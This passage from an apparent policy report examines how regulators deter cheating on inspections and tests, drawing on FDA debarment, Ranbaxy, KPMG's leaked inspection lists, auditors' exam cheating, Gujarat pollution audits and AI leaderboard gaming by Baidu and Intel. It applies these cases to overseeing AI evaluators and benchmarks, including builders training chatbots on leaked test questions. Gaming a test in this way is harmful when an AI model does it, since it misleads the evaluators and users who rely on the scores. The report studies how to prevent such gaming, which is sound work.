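| Firm | Federal misdemeanour or state felony relating to a generic application; conspiracy | optional | up to 5 years |
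| Individual | Lesser drug-related convictions; some other felonies, such as fraud; taking part in the crime; being a senior manager who knew of it and did nothing | optional | up to 5 years |

A debarred firm can't submit generic drug applications or help others with theirs. A debarred individual can't work in any capacity for a company that has an approved or pending drug application, which seems to rule out even jobs unrelated to the application. Employers do much of the enforcement. Every applicant has to certify that it used no debarred person on the application, and a company that knowingly employs one faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

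A firm under mandatory debarment can apply for release after a year. It must show that it has corrected the causes of the offence, and audits must show that its pending applications are free of fraud. It can be released sooner if its board and senior managers neither authorised nor recklessly tolerated the crime, everyone involved has left the relevant work, and the firm promptly disclosed all wrongdoing, cooperated fully and limited the harm to the public.

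FDA can end an individual's permanent debarment after at least a year if the person has given investigators substantial help. It debarred Perkal in November 1993 and ended his debarment for this reason in September 1998. A permanent penalty that can be ended this way gives people who know about a fraud a strong reason to talk, although Perkal talked before FDA debarred him.

The Act also covers the period before a conviction. FDA can refuse a company's generic applications for up to 18 months during a criminal investigation, and for another 18 if prosecutors bring charges. In serious cases, FDA must suspend sales of the drugs concerned. But if the case rests on bribery or false statements and patients would otherwise run short of a drug, it must let that drug stay on sale.

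### Many individuals, no firms

In February 2026, FDA's debarment list for drug applications had about 150 people on it, including Vitarine's head of research and two former Bolar executives, whom FDA debarred in 1993. The total is about 210 when people whose debarment has ended are included. No firms appear on either the current list or the list of ended debarments.

Companies were still committing the relevant crimes. *FDA's Faulty Safeguards Against Corruption* (2008), by the minority staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, identifies generic drug companies whose felony convictions made them eligible for debarment. The staff also found that FDA had debarred 71 individuals in 15 years, 32 of them from the original scandal. In recent cases, FDA had taken more than 38 months on average to begin proceedings and sometimes missed the Act's five-year deadline, whereas the Federal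 Communications Commission took about eight months to complete a debarment.

The severity of a penalty can only partly explain why authorities avoid using it. FDA permanently excluded dozens of individuals but never used the milder penalty for firms, which can be as short as a year. In those first 15 years, it also used optional debarment, which lasts at most five years, only nine times.

One explanation is that excluding a firm harms its customers and innocent employees, while excluding a person mostly harms that person. Another, from the House staff, is that FDA had no regulations or internal guidance on when to debar, each of its centres made its own arrangements, and nobody seemed to work on debarment full time. The staff worked for a Republican congressman who wanted to cut FDA's budget over the issue, but their figures are specific enough to take seriously. Both explanations are probably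 partly right.

A penalty stops deterring companies once they notice that nobody imposes it, whatever the reason. In the earlier example, debarment from three future products was just enough to deter a builder with only 200 in cash. If the regulator debars only half the builders it catches, the expected loss falls from 38 to 29. Gaming saves the builder 35, so it becomes profitable again.

### Ranbaxy

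Ranbaxy, an Indian company that sold generic drugs in the United States, was a much larger test of the integrity policy. In September 2008, FDA issued an import alert against three of the company's Indian plants over poor manufacturing. In February 2009, it accused the plant at Paonta Sahib of falsifying data and test results in drug applications, and it stopped reviewing applications that relied on the plant's data.

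In January 2012, Ranbaxy signed a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement that required it to audit applications containing data from the affected plants, withdraw any with false data, set up a separate office for data reliability and hire an outside auditor. Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) reports that a Ranbaxy subsidiary then pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including making false statements to the FDA. The settlement cost $500 million, with $150 million for a criminal fine and forfeiture and the rest for civil claims.

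FDA didn't need a conviction to use the integrity policy, which took effect more than four years before the guilty plea. But the policy did not keep Ranbaxy out of the market. Gaffney (2013), in *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Felony Charges in Largest False Claims Case Ever*, writes that the company largely escaped the effects of the import alert until 2012. The stop on reviews covered applications that depended on one plant, so a company with several plants could carry on at the others.

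Ranbaxy's regulatory problems continued after the settlement. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists a September 2013 letter, four months after the plea, about a violation of the consent decree. That month, FDA also prohibited another Ranbaxy plant, at Mohali, from making drugs for the American market.

FDA's lists show that Ranbaxy never became the first debarred firm, although a conviction for lying to FDA about generic drugs looks close to what Congress had in mind. It's not clear why Ranbaxy wasn't debarred. Debarment might have depended on which statements the felonies concerned. Also, the company that pleaded guilty was a subsidiary, so debarring it might not have stopped the parent company from applying for drug approvals.

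### Exclusion compared with fines

Exclusion deters even companies that can't pay a large fine. The more a company expects to earn from future products, the more it loses by being excluded, and nobody has to estimate that amount. Bolar's criminal fine, by contrast, had a legal limit unrelated to its sales.

Exclusion can greatly reduce competition, as the Dyazide case shows. Vitarine and Bolar had both withdrawn their copies by early 1990. Citeline's *Geneva Pharmaceuticals Has First Legitimate AB-Rated Generic Dyazide* reports that FDA took two years and four months to approve an honest equivalent, submitted in March 1989. Patients had no equivalent generic to buy for more than a year. Partly because of the rivals' fraud, FDA had required the honest company to run extra tests.

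But most of this damage came from withdrawing approvals, which FDA could hardly avoid when nobody had shown that the copies worked like the original. Debarring a firm under the 1992 Act blocks only new applications and leaves its approved drugs on sale. It reduces future competition, but it shouldn't cause a sudden shortage. A regulator that hesitates to debar firms for fear of cutting off supply may therefore be overestimating the harm.

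Regulators can also make it easier to win approval honestly. SmithKline's Dyazide was poorly absorbed, which probably made it hard for generic makers to match. John Dingell, the congressman whose subcommittee had investigated the scandal, suggested accepting a copy if its absorption fell within the range of two batches of SmithKline's drug. That would have brought competitors back sooner and given companies less reason to cheat.

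## Audit firms that obtained the inspection list and the exam answers

Vitarine and Bolar sent the laboratory the wrong sample. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, found out in advance which of its audits its regulator would inspect.

Audit firms check the accounts of companies that sell shares to the public, and since 2002 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected US audit firms. It can examine only a small part of their work. For its 2020 inspection of KPMG, the PCAOB (2021) selected 47 audits, plus six more to see how the pandemic had affected the firm, and reviewed a portion of each. The most serious finding, according to a later report on KPMG (PCAOB, 2026), is that the firm signed an audit report without enough supporting evidence.

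The board chooses which audits to inspect by confidential criteria and keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, 400 of them with serious gaps. An inspector who examines 50 at random should find about 20 flawed audits. If the firm learns which 50 were chosen and repairs those 20 files, the inspector finds none, and 380 flawed audits remain. Similarly, when a builder trains its chatbot on leaked test questions, the chatbot does better on the test but its faults outside the test remain.

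### How KPMG used the list

In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, or 46 percent, up from 34 percent the year before. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was highly critical, and KPMG made improving its inspection results a priority. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes what KPMG did next.

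KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. He brought the board's confidential list of planned inspections for 2015 and the criteria for selecting them. KPMG had already locked the files on all but two of the listed audits, so it could not rework much. It used the information to prepare partners for the inspectors' questions.

In March 2016, Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader who had just missed a promotion, phoned Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who now worked at KPMG, and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients on the inspection list. KPMG had already signed these audits, but professional standards gave it 45 days to assemble the final files. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the audit papers for seven banks on the list and proposed changes. To hide the reason for the review, a partner told the audit teams that the firm was doing routine work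 on all 35 banks in a monitoring programme.

The U.S. Department of Justice adds that in some cases the reviewers did audit work that the original teams had left out. This work may have made the seven audits sounder, but it came after investors already had the reports, and it did not improve the audits of banks that were not on the list.

That year the PCAOB had no criticism of how KPMG audited banks' general allowances for bad loans, which had been a regular weakness. It cited two of the reworked audits as examples of especially good quality. After learning of the leak, the board inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in the same area in six of them. If six in ten was the true rate, the chance of seven audits in a row escaping criticism would be about 1 in 600. The comparison is rough, since the replacement banks may have been harder to audit, but it suggests that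 most of the improvement was false.

In February 2017, Wada passed on what appeared to be the final list of 47 audits. The audits were still under way, so KPMG could have changed much more. A partner whom Sweet had warned about an inspection suspected a leak. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB.

KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days of signing, so a leaked inspection list is much less useful once they are locked. An AI regulator could similarly take a sealed copy of the model before anyone outside its staff knows which questions it will ask.

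### The settlement and the overturned convictions

In June 2019, KPMG admitted the facts and agreed to pay $50 million, a penalty that also covered cheating on internal exams. It had to review its ethics controls and pay for an independent consultant, who made the final decision if the two disagreed about what to change. The consultant could not take other work from KPMG for two years afterwards, which reduced the temptation to please the client. KPMG's auditors had to take 12 hours of ethics training a year for at least three years, and its chief executive had to certify compliance.

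The SEC could have barred KPMG from auditing listed companies, temporarily or permanently, but it censured the firm instead. Like the FDA, it seems reluctant to exclude firms. Because there are only four very large audit firms, a ban would also have left many companies with little choice of auditor.

More training was an odd remedy for this firm, because some of the exams its auditors cheated on were part of extra training that a 2017 settlement over a bad audit had required. A regulator that orders a remedy with a test at the end also has to protect that test from cheating.

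Prosecutors charged Wada and five people from KPMG. In March 2019, a jury acquitted Wada and David Middendorf, KPMG's head of audit quality, of conspiring to defraud the SEC, but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free while they appealed. The other four pleaded guilty.

Courts later threw out all six convictions. Wire fraud requires the offender to seek property, and in 2022 an appeals court decided in another case that a government agency's confidential plans for new regulations were not property. Prosecutors then conceded in a July 2023 filing (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, *Motion Information Statement*) that the inspection lists had value only for regulating. After that, the courts threw out the convictions one by one. Holder's was the last, and by then she had served her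 eight months in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

Some of the professional penalties depended on the convictions too. Going Concern's *SEC Takes Away Privileges From Another Felon in KPMG PCAOB Scandal* reports that the SEC suspended Middendorf and Wada because they were convicted felons. By contrast, Compliance Week reported in 2022 that the PCAOB had fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for poor supervision. That fine required no proof that anyone had stolen property.

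Secret test questions are valuable in much the same way as inspection lists. A legislature that wants to punish people for leaking or buying the questions should make that a specific offence, because general fraud law may not cover it.

### Cheating on the auditors' own exams

The exam cases involve a simpler test, with a pass mark and a penalty for failing. KPMG's auditors had three attempts at each training exam. After a third failure, they had to repeat the training and could not do audit work until they passed. They also understood that failing could reduce their pay.

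Many auditors, including partners who asked their subordinates for help, sent each other the answers. Others found that the web link to an exam contained the required score. By changing that number, some passed with less than 25 percent of their answers correct. Nobody reported the answer sharing to the firm's ethics hotline before the firm investigated. The SEC (2020) later charged three former partners with sharing answers and with misconduct during the investigation.

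Ernst & Young (EY) auditors also cheated on exams. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022) reports that between 2012 and 2015, over 200 of them exploited a software flaw that let them pass with as little as one correct answer. EY disciplined staff and issued warnings but added no controls to detect further cheating. From 2017 to 2021, 49 of its auditors sent or received answers to ethics exams for accountants' licences, and hundreds cheated on other courses. Some blamed their workload, and others said they had repeatedly failed the exams.

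EY's larger problem began on 19 June 2019, two days after the KPMG settlement. That day, its US chair reminded all staff not to cheat, the SEC asked the firm about complaints of cheating, and an employee reported receiving the answers to an ethics exam. The next day, EY gave the SEC a list of five old matters, which implied that it had no current problem. Senior lawyers knew of the employee's report by 21 June, but EY never corrected its answer. The SEC learned the truth from the PCAOB nine months after asking EY. EY paid $100 million, which the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022) calls the agency's largest penalty on an audit firm.

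*US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands for Exam Cheating* (Ho, 2024) reports that over 500 people at KPMG in the Netherlands shared exam answers between 2017 and 2022. The firm repeatedly misled the PCAOB about what it knew. Its chief executive learned that its statements were wrong but told nobody until a second whistleblower came forward months later, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *PCAOB Auditor Cheating Reflects Inappropriate Tone at the Top*. The PCAOB (2024) fined the firm $25 million, a record for the board, and barred its former head of assurance.

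In June 2025, the board fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte and PwC $3 million each and EY's Dutch firm $2.5 million. Hundreds of people at each firm had cheated over five years. Deloitte's chief quality officer, who had received answers shortly before a compulsory test, resigned, according to Accountancy Age's *Big Four firms fined over exam cheating scandal* (2025). The Dutch regulator, the AFM, also put all three firms under intensive supervision, according to its announcement, *Deloitte, PwC and EY fined for exam fraud, now under intensive supervision* (2025).

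### How large were the fines?

Neither SEC order compares the penalty with the firm's revenue. The table shows each fine as a share of annual revenue for two hypothetical firms with round revenue figures. KPMG's and EY's American firms are closer to the larger figure or above it, and the Dutch firms are closer to the smaller one.

| Fine | Amount | Firm with revenue of $1 billion | Firm with revenue of $10 billion |
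|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, 2019 | $50 million | 5% | 0.5% |
| EY, 2022 | $100 million | 10% | 1% |
| KPMG Netherlands, 2024 | $25 million | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Deloitte and PwC Netherlands, 2025 | $3 million each | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| EY Netherlands, 2025 | $2.5 million | 0.25% | 0.025% |

On this rough basis, KPMG's American firm was fined about two days' revenue. Going Concern's *SEC Says $50 Million Fine For KPMG Is ‘Significant’ and ‘Appropriate’* argued at the time that even double that fine would have seemed too low. KPMG Netherlands paid half as much in dollars but probably a larger share of its revenue.

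A firm's revenue shows whether it will feel a fine, but deterrence depends on what it gained by cheating. Suppose cheating saved each person 50 hours over five years, and each hour was worth $200 to the firm (invented figures), for a gain of $10,000 per person. KPMG Netherlands paid slightly less than $50,000 per person involved, so its fine would outweigh the gain if the chance of being caught was above about one in five. If 500 people cheated at Deloitte Netherlands, its fine came to $6,000 each, which is less than the gain even if detection was certain, though investigations, resignations and closer supervision add to the firm's losses.

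A fine on the firm affects the employees who cheat only if the firm then puts pressure on them. EY warned its employees about cheating but wasn't checking for it, so the warnings did little to change their chance of getting caught.

### What lying to investigators should cost

When an investigator asks about gaming, the firm can tell the truth and pay the ordinary fine, or lie and pay the larger fine only if the lie is discovered. Lying therefore lowers the firm's expected fine whenever the chance of discovery is less than the ordinary fine divided by the larger one.

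The Dutch cases offer the closest comparison between the fines for misleading a regulator and for cooperating with it. KPMG paid $25 million after misleading the PCAOB, while Deloitte paid $3 million after cooperating. A firm that expected those two fines would gain by lying only if it thought the chance of exposure was below 12 percent. Lying probably accounts for less than the full $22 million difference, because KPMG's case also involved its head of assurance and a chief executive who stayed silent.

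The SEC did not say how much of EY's $100 million fine was for misleading investigators. Suppose an honest answer would have cost EY $50 million, as much as KPMG paid for cheating on exams and using stolen lists. EY would have expected to pay less by staying silent unless it thought the chance of exposure was above one in two. Doubling the fine for a lie seems too weak a deterrent when investigators depend on the firm's own answers. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Imposes Largest-Ever Audit-Firm Penalty in Exam-Cheating Case* infers that the SEC investigated no further after EY's reply, so the lie probably delayed the case.

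EY's conduct also shows why a rule against false statements needs a duty to correct them. Even if the people who wrote EY's answer had not yet heard about the tip, the firm could not claim ignorance in the following months, when its lawyers and senior managers discussed the matter and left the answer uncorrected. A benchmark regulator could require a builder to correct any answer within, say, ten days of learning that it is wrong, and increase the fine for each further week of delay.

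### How much credit for owning up?

KPMG reported both the leak and the exam cheating, and the SEC took this into account, along with the firm's cooperation and corrective steps. The SEC acknowledged EY's thorough investigation of the cheating but found that EY had not cooperated over its misleading answer. Treating the two separately makes sense, since a firm shouldn't be able to reduce its penalty for a lie by investigating something else well.

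Neither order states what the fine would have been without the credit. In 2025, the PCAOB said only that the three Dutch firms would have faced "significantly larger" fines if they had cooperated less, according to CFO Dive. A firm deciding whether to come forward needs a number to weigh against its chance of being caught. EPA, by contrast, publishes the percentage that a carmaker can save by repairing its cars.

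The credit should also shrink the longer a firm waits to report. EY decided not to tell the PCAOB until it knew the extent of the cheating and had a credible plan, which took four more months. A regulator could give full credit for a short early notice and accept the details later.

KPMG reported the leak after one of its own partners became suspicious. Once several people inside a firm know about gaming, the firm can no longer count on them all to keep quiet, and even a modest discount on the penalty may persuade it to report. Protecting employees who speak up therefore makes the discount more effective.

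### Did the fines fail, or did detection improve?

The best evidence that the fines failed is that 91 EY auditors still asked for, used or shared answers after EY's chair told staff about the $50 million penalty on KPMG. The Dutch cheating also continued for about three years after that penalty. The PCAOB sanctioned nine firms for exam cheating between 2021 and April 2024, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, and the three Dutch cases of 2025 bring the total to at least 12.

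But regulators were also looking harder. The SEC questioned EY within two days of the KPMG settlement, and Bloomberg Law reports that the PCAOB pursued exam cheating aggressively after Erica Williams took charge in 2022. With more scrutiny, the number of cases could rise even if cheating fell. Suppose 40 of 100 firms cheat and regulators catch 5 percent of them, which gives two cases. If the fines then halve the number of cheating firms to 20 while the detection rate rises to 30 percent, regulators bring six cases.

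The timing is also inconclusive. The cheating at all four Dutch firms stopped in 2022, the year of EY's fine, but 2022 may only be when the firms began to investigate. Nobody knows how many of EY's auditors would have cheated without the news about KPMG.

A future fall in cases would be just as hard to interpret, because a weaker regulator would also bring fewer cases. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update* (2025) reports that the original version of a large US tax and spending bill would have dissolved the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. Congress dropped the proposal.

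Regulators therefore cannot tell from the record of fines whether the penalties worked. They could find out by measuring cheating the same way every year. For example, each firm could give a random group of staff a supervised exam and compare the results with their unsupervised scores. If the gap narrowed after one firm received a large fine, and narrowed more at firms under the same regulator than at other firms, the fine probably helped.

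## Pollution audits in Gujarat: changing how auditors are paid and checked

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat offer better evidence than the fines for exam cheating about what keeps auditors honest, because researchers tested a reform there experimentally. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided industrial plants into two groups and reformed the audits of only one. The reform changed how auditors got their work, who paid them and who checked their readings, but left the penalties for pollution unchanged.

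### Auditors that the plants chose and paid

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to send the state's Pollution Control Board a yearly audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do with financial auditors like KPMG.

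The penalties were severe on paper. The board could close a plant that submitted no audit and cut off its water and electricity. It could also decertify an auditor that filed a false report and void that auditor's reports on other plants.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports too unreliable to act on, and because it didn't follow them up, industry went to court to have the audits abolished.

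Duflo and colleagues had engineering colleges repeat some of the auditors' measurements without warning. For particles in boiler smoke, the legal limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 73 percent of plants were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the limit, and the colleges found 59 percent.

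A cluster of readings just under a limit can occur without anyone lying, because plants might clean up just enough to comply, or the government might have set the limit where most plants could barely meet it. In either case, the repeat measurements would have shown the same cluster, but they didn't. They also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because inventing a figure just under the limit costs less than measuring a low one.

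### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in the audit years 2009 and 2010. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers and the board made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which the researchers funded.
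3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

The higher fee alone can't explain much. It was 21,000 rupees above the old price, but travelling to the plant and analysing the samples cost about 26,000. An auditor that did the work properly therefore earned about 5,000 less per audit than one that had measured nothing under the old system.

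The accuracy score averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the repeat readings, so an overstatement for one pollutant could cancel an understatement for another. A benchmark regulator should avoid this weakness by averaging the size of the errors, whatever their direction.

### How much reporting and pollution improved

The table gives the main effects, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely readings of a pollutant vary.

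| Outcome | Old system | Change under the reform | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | −23.4 points | −31 to −16 |
| Readings falsely reported as just under the limit | 27.0% | −18.5 points | −25 to −12 |
| Average understatement of pollution | 0.30 SD | −0.21 SD | −0.35 to −0.07 |
| Actual pollution | | −0.21 SD | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Readings actually within the limit | 57.3% | +2.7 points | −3 to +8 |

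False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the reformed group than at one outside it, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop. The firms' staff could evidently measure pollution accurately when they had a reason to.

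The fall in pollution is less certain. It came mainly from water pollution, and the estimate partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the effect shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations and was of borderline statistical significance. They had reason to think the extreme readings were real because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

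Even the smaller effect could matter for a river. Biochemical oxygen demand, one of the pollution measures, indicates how much oxygen the waste will use up in the water. Its limit was 30 milligrams per litre and its standard deviation was 203, so a fall of 0.11 standard deviations would be about 22 milligrams per litre.

The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, but the number of readings within the limit did not clearly increase. The board's penalties explain this fairly well. Plants at less than 1.5 times the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in under 10 percent of cases, compared with over 70 percent for plants above ten times the limit. Once the reports became more accurate, the worst polluters had much more reason to fear penalties, while a plant slightly over the limit still had little reason to pay for filters.

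About 30 percent of the plants submitted no audit in a typical year, with or without the reform. The final pollution survey included such plants, so the measured fall in pollution doesn't come from leaving them out.

### Which of the changes worked?

The experiment introduced random assignment, the fixed fee and the repeat measurements together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each measure depended on the others. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the figures. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip it.

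The accuracy payments began a year later, so their effect is easier to isolate. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group at the start of the second year, after allowing for trends. The timing suggests that the payments contributed to the jump, but something else could have changed that year.

Tentative evidence also suggests that the repeat measurements mattered. Late in the experiment, the colleges began checking some plants that were still audited under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked then reported more accurately at other plants under that system.

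The reform cost about $1,300 per plant and may have brought benefits of $7,300, although Duflo and colleagues call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade if the people repeating the measurements started colluding with the auditors, which a two-year experiment was unlikely to reveal.

Gujarat later adopted much of the package. *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms*, published by 3ie, which helped fund the research, describes a revised scheme dated January 2015 with random allocation, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors. It does not mention paying auditors for accuracy.

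India's national rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility. Random assignment may achieve little if nobody repeats the auditors' measurements.

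### More inspections or better-aimed ones?

The board also sends its own staff to inspect plants, and the same researchers tested whether more of these visits would reduce pollution. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, each plant in the treatment group was due to receive one inspection in the first quarter and then have a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The board could not choose which of these plants received the extra visits.

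*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose. When inspectors could choose which plants to visit, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

Using simulations from a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the board targets reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This helps explain why doubling the number of inspections achieved so little.

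The board's targeting was useful even though the board had poor information about which plants were polluting, and more accurate audits could improve the targeting. A benchmark regulator could likewise send most of its investigators to builders whose scores look suspicious, for example because customers' complaints don't match the test results.

Repeat tests of evaluators should still include a random sample, so that evaluators can't do as KPMG did and be careful only with the work they expect the regulator to check.

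### Where the penalty should fall

The Gujarat experiment suggests that a penalty on the builder works only if the evaluator has a reason to report the truth. The board's threats were real, since it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. But plants had less reason to fear those threats while they could buy a clean report. Without increasing any fine, the reform gave the dirtiest plants a reason to cut pollution.

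A regulator could punish evaluators for false reports instead, but the penalty would have to be large if builders still chose their evaluators. Suppose passing gamed systems wins an evaluator five extra contracts, each with a profit of $1 million. If the regulator repeats one test in five and always recognises a false result, an evaluator that is caught must lose more than $25 million for honest reporting to be more profitable.

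If the regulator assigns the contracts, an evaluator wins no extra business by being lenient. It may still save, say, $500,000 by skipping the test, but a $2.5 million penalty is enough to outweigh that saving. Having the regulator assign contracts reduces the necessary penalty by 90 percent in this example.

Evaluators who cheat often are also easier to catch than builders. If an evaluator files one false report, the regulator has a 20 percent chance of repeating that test. If it files ten, the regulator has an 89 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. But a single mismatch in Gujarat could have been due to daily variation in pollution. With a chatbot, the regulator could keep a sealed copy of the tested version and run the same questions on it, so a large mismatch would be stronger evidence.

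Random assignment doesn't prevent bribery. In the worked example, gaming saves the builder $35 million, so the builder could offer an evaluator almost that much to overlook the gaming. If one test in five is repeated, the evaluator would have to face a loss of $175 million if caught before it would refuse, which is probably more than most evaluators own. The regulator therefore needs to punish the builder for offering the bribe as well as the evaluator for taking it.

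AI evaluation may also need longer assignments than pollution audits. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when the work is complex and they need time to learn about the client. The regulator would need enough qualified evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment.

### Paying AI evaluators for what they catch

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that paying evaluators a reward for each unsafe system they find would fail to make them look harder. They model a market in which the government requires AI builders to use private evaluators, and they compare two ways for the government to pay those evaluators. It can pay only when an evaluator catches an unsafe builder, which they call a bounty, or it can pay unless the evaluator misses one, which they call a vigilant incentive.

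Each evaluator decides whether to be careful, which lowers its payoff by 1, or careless, which has no effect on its payoff. A careful evaluator catches an unsafe builder with probability 0.6 in the main example, and a careless one never does. Builders see which kind of evaluator they face before they decide whether to work safely. Unsafe builders develop their systems faster, but risk a disaster and have to slow down if an evaluator catches them.

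With a payment of 1.2, the evaluator's average profit is:

| What builders do | Paid for catches: careful / careless | Paid unless it misses: careful / careless |
|---|---|---|
| Always work safely | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Never work safely | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
| Work safely only under a careful evaluator | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

Under the bounty, evaluators always do better by being careless. A bounty above 1.67 would make care worthwhile when every builder was unsafe, but builders with careful evaluators would then start working safely. Those evaluators would have nothing to catch, so they would stop investing in care, and the builders would become unsafe again.

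Under the vigilant incentive, careful evaluators earn more than careless ones in the last row, where their care makes builders work safely. Bova and colleagues simulate 50 evaluators and 50 builders that tend to copy their more successful peers. With this incentive, many evaluators become careful in the cases where society would benefit from safer work but builders would otherwise neglect it. Some remain careless, partly because they can relax once builders work safely. Larger payments would make more evaluators careful, but could also slow down builders whose systems pose little risk.

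The payoffs above assume that the government discovers every miss, and the result depends heavily on that monitoring. If the government discovers only one miss in five, a careless evaluator keeps its payment four times out of five, and the payment has to exceed 5 instead of 1 to make care the more profitable choice. The government could instead keep the payment at 1.2 and add a fine of at least 3.8 for each miss it discovers.

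The model also leaves out false accusations, bribes, and builders' ability to choose a lenient evaluator. Including false accusations could make a bounty look even worse, since an evaluator paid for catches has a reason to call safe systems unsafe.

Bova and colleagues base their conclusion on theory and simulation, not field evidence. The Gujarat reform resembles their vigilant incentive because it paid auditors regardless of what they found and, in the second year, paid them less if their readings were inaccurate. But no auditors in the experiment worked for bounties, so it can't show whether bounties or the vigilant incentive works better.

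## AI leaderboards: disqualification, and tests redesigned so that gaming does not pay

The operators of AI leaderboards can strike out a score, refuse a builder's next entry or change the test. They cannot shut a builder down, whereas the state board that Gujarat's auditors reported to could close a plant. Builders take part because a high place brings them customers and publicity. The best-known disputes concern image recognition, processor speed and chat, but the operator of a voluntary safety benchmark would have the same options.

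### Baidu's 200 submissions

The ImageNet challenge was a yearly image recognition contest run by university researchers. Each team's program sorted 100,000 test images into 1,000 categories, and a server that held the right answers scored their submissions. According to the server's page, teams could not "make more than 2 submissions per week".

ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company, had made at least 200 submissions from at least 30 accounts between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015. At two submissions a week, the total would have been fewer than 50. The team made more than 40 submissions in one five-day period in March.

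A team that makes extra submissions can publish the best result from many slightly different versions, and it can use the test scores to decide what to work on next. According to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58 percent in May 2015, against 4.8 percent for Google and 4.94 percent for Microsoft, which put it 0.22 percentage points ahead of Google. If a team submitted 200 equally good versions that made independent errors, luck alone would put the best about 0.18 points ahead of the average. Similar versions mostly fail on the same images, so luck probably helped less than that, but nobody can say how much the team learned from the scores.

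The organisers told Baidu's team that its results were not comparable with other teams' and asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. The press called this a ban. The organisers explained that any new entry would build on the tainted results and that the contest's tasks shared some data.

Baidu imposed the harsher penalties itself. It dismissed team leader Ren Wu, introduced staff training and set up a scientific advisory board. Wu denied cheating. He argued that the limit applied to each person, so the team's five co-authors could have submitted about 260 times. But he admitted that the team had twice gone over ten submissions in a week, which broke the rule even on his reading, and his argument doesn't explain why five people needed 30 accounts. Still, a rule that said "each team" would have left much less room for his defence.

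### Intel's compiler

SPEC, an industry body, publishes benchmarks that computer makers use to compare processors. In February 2024 it ruled against a version of Intel's compiler, which translates programs into processor instructions. The compiler sped up one of the test programs "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", according to the note reproduced in ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024). SPEC said it would publish no more results that used this optimisation.

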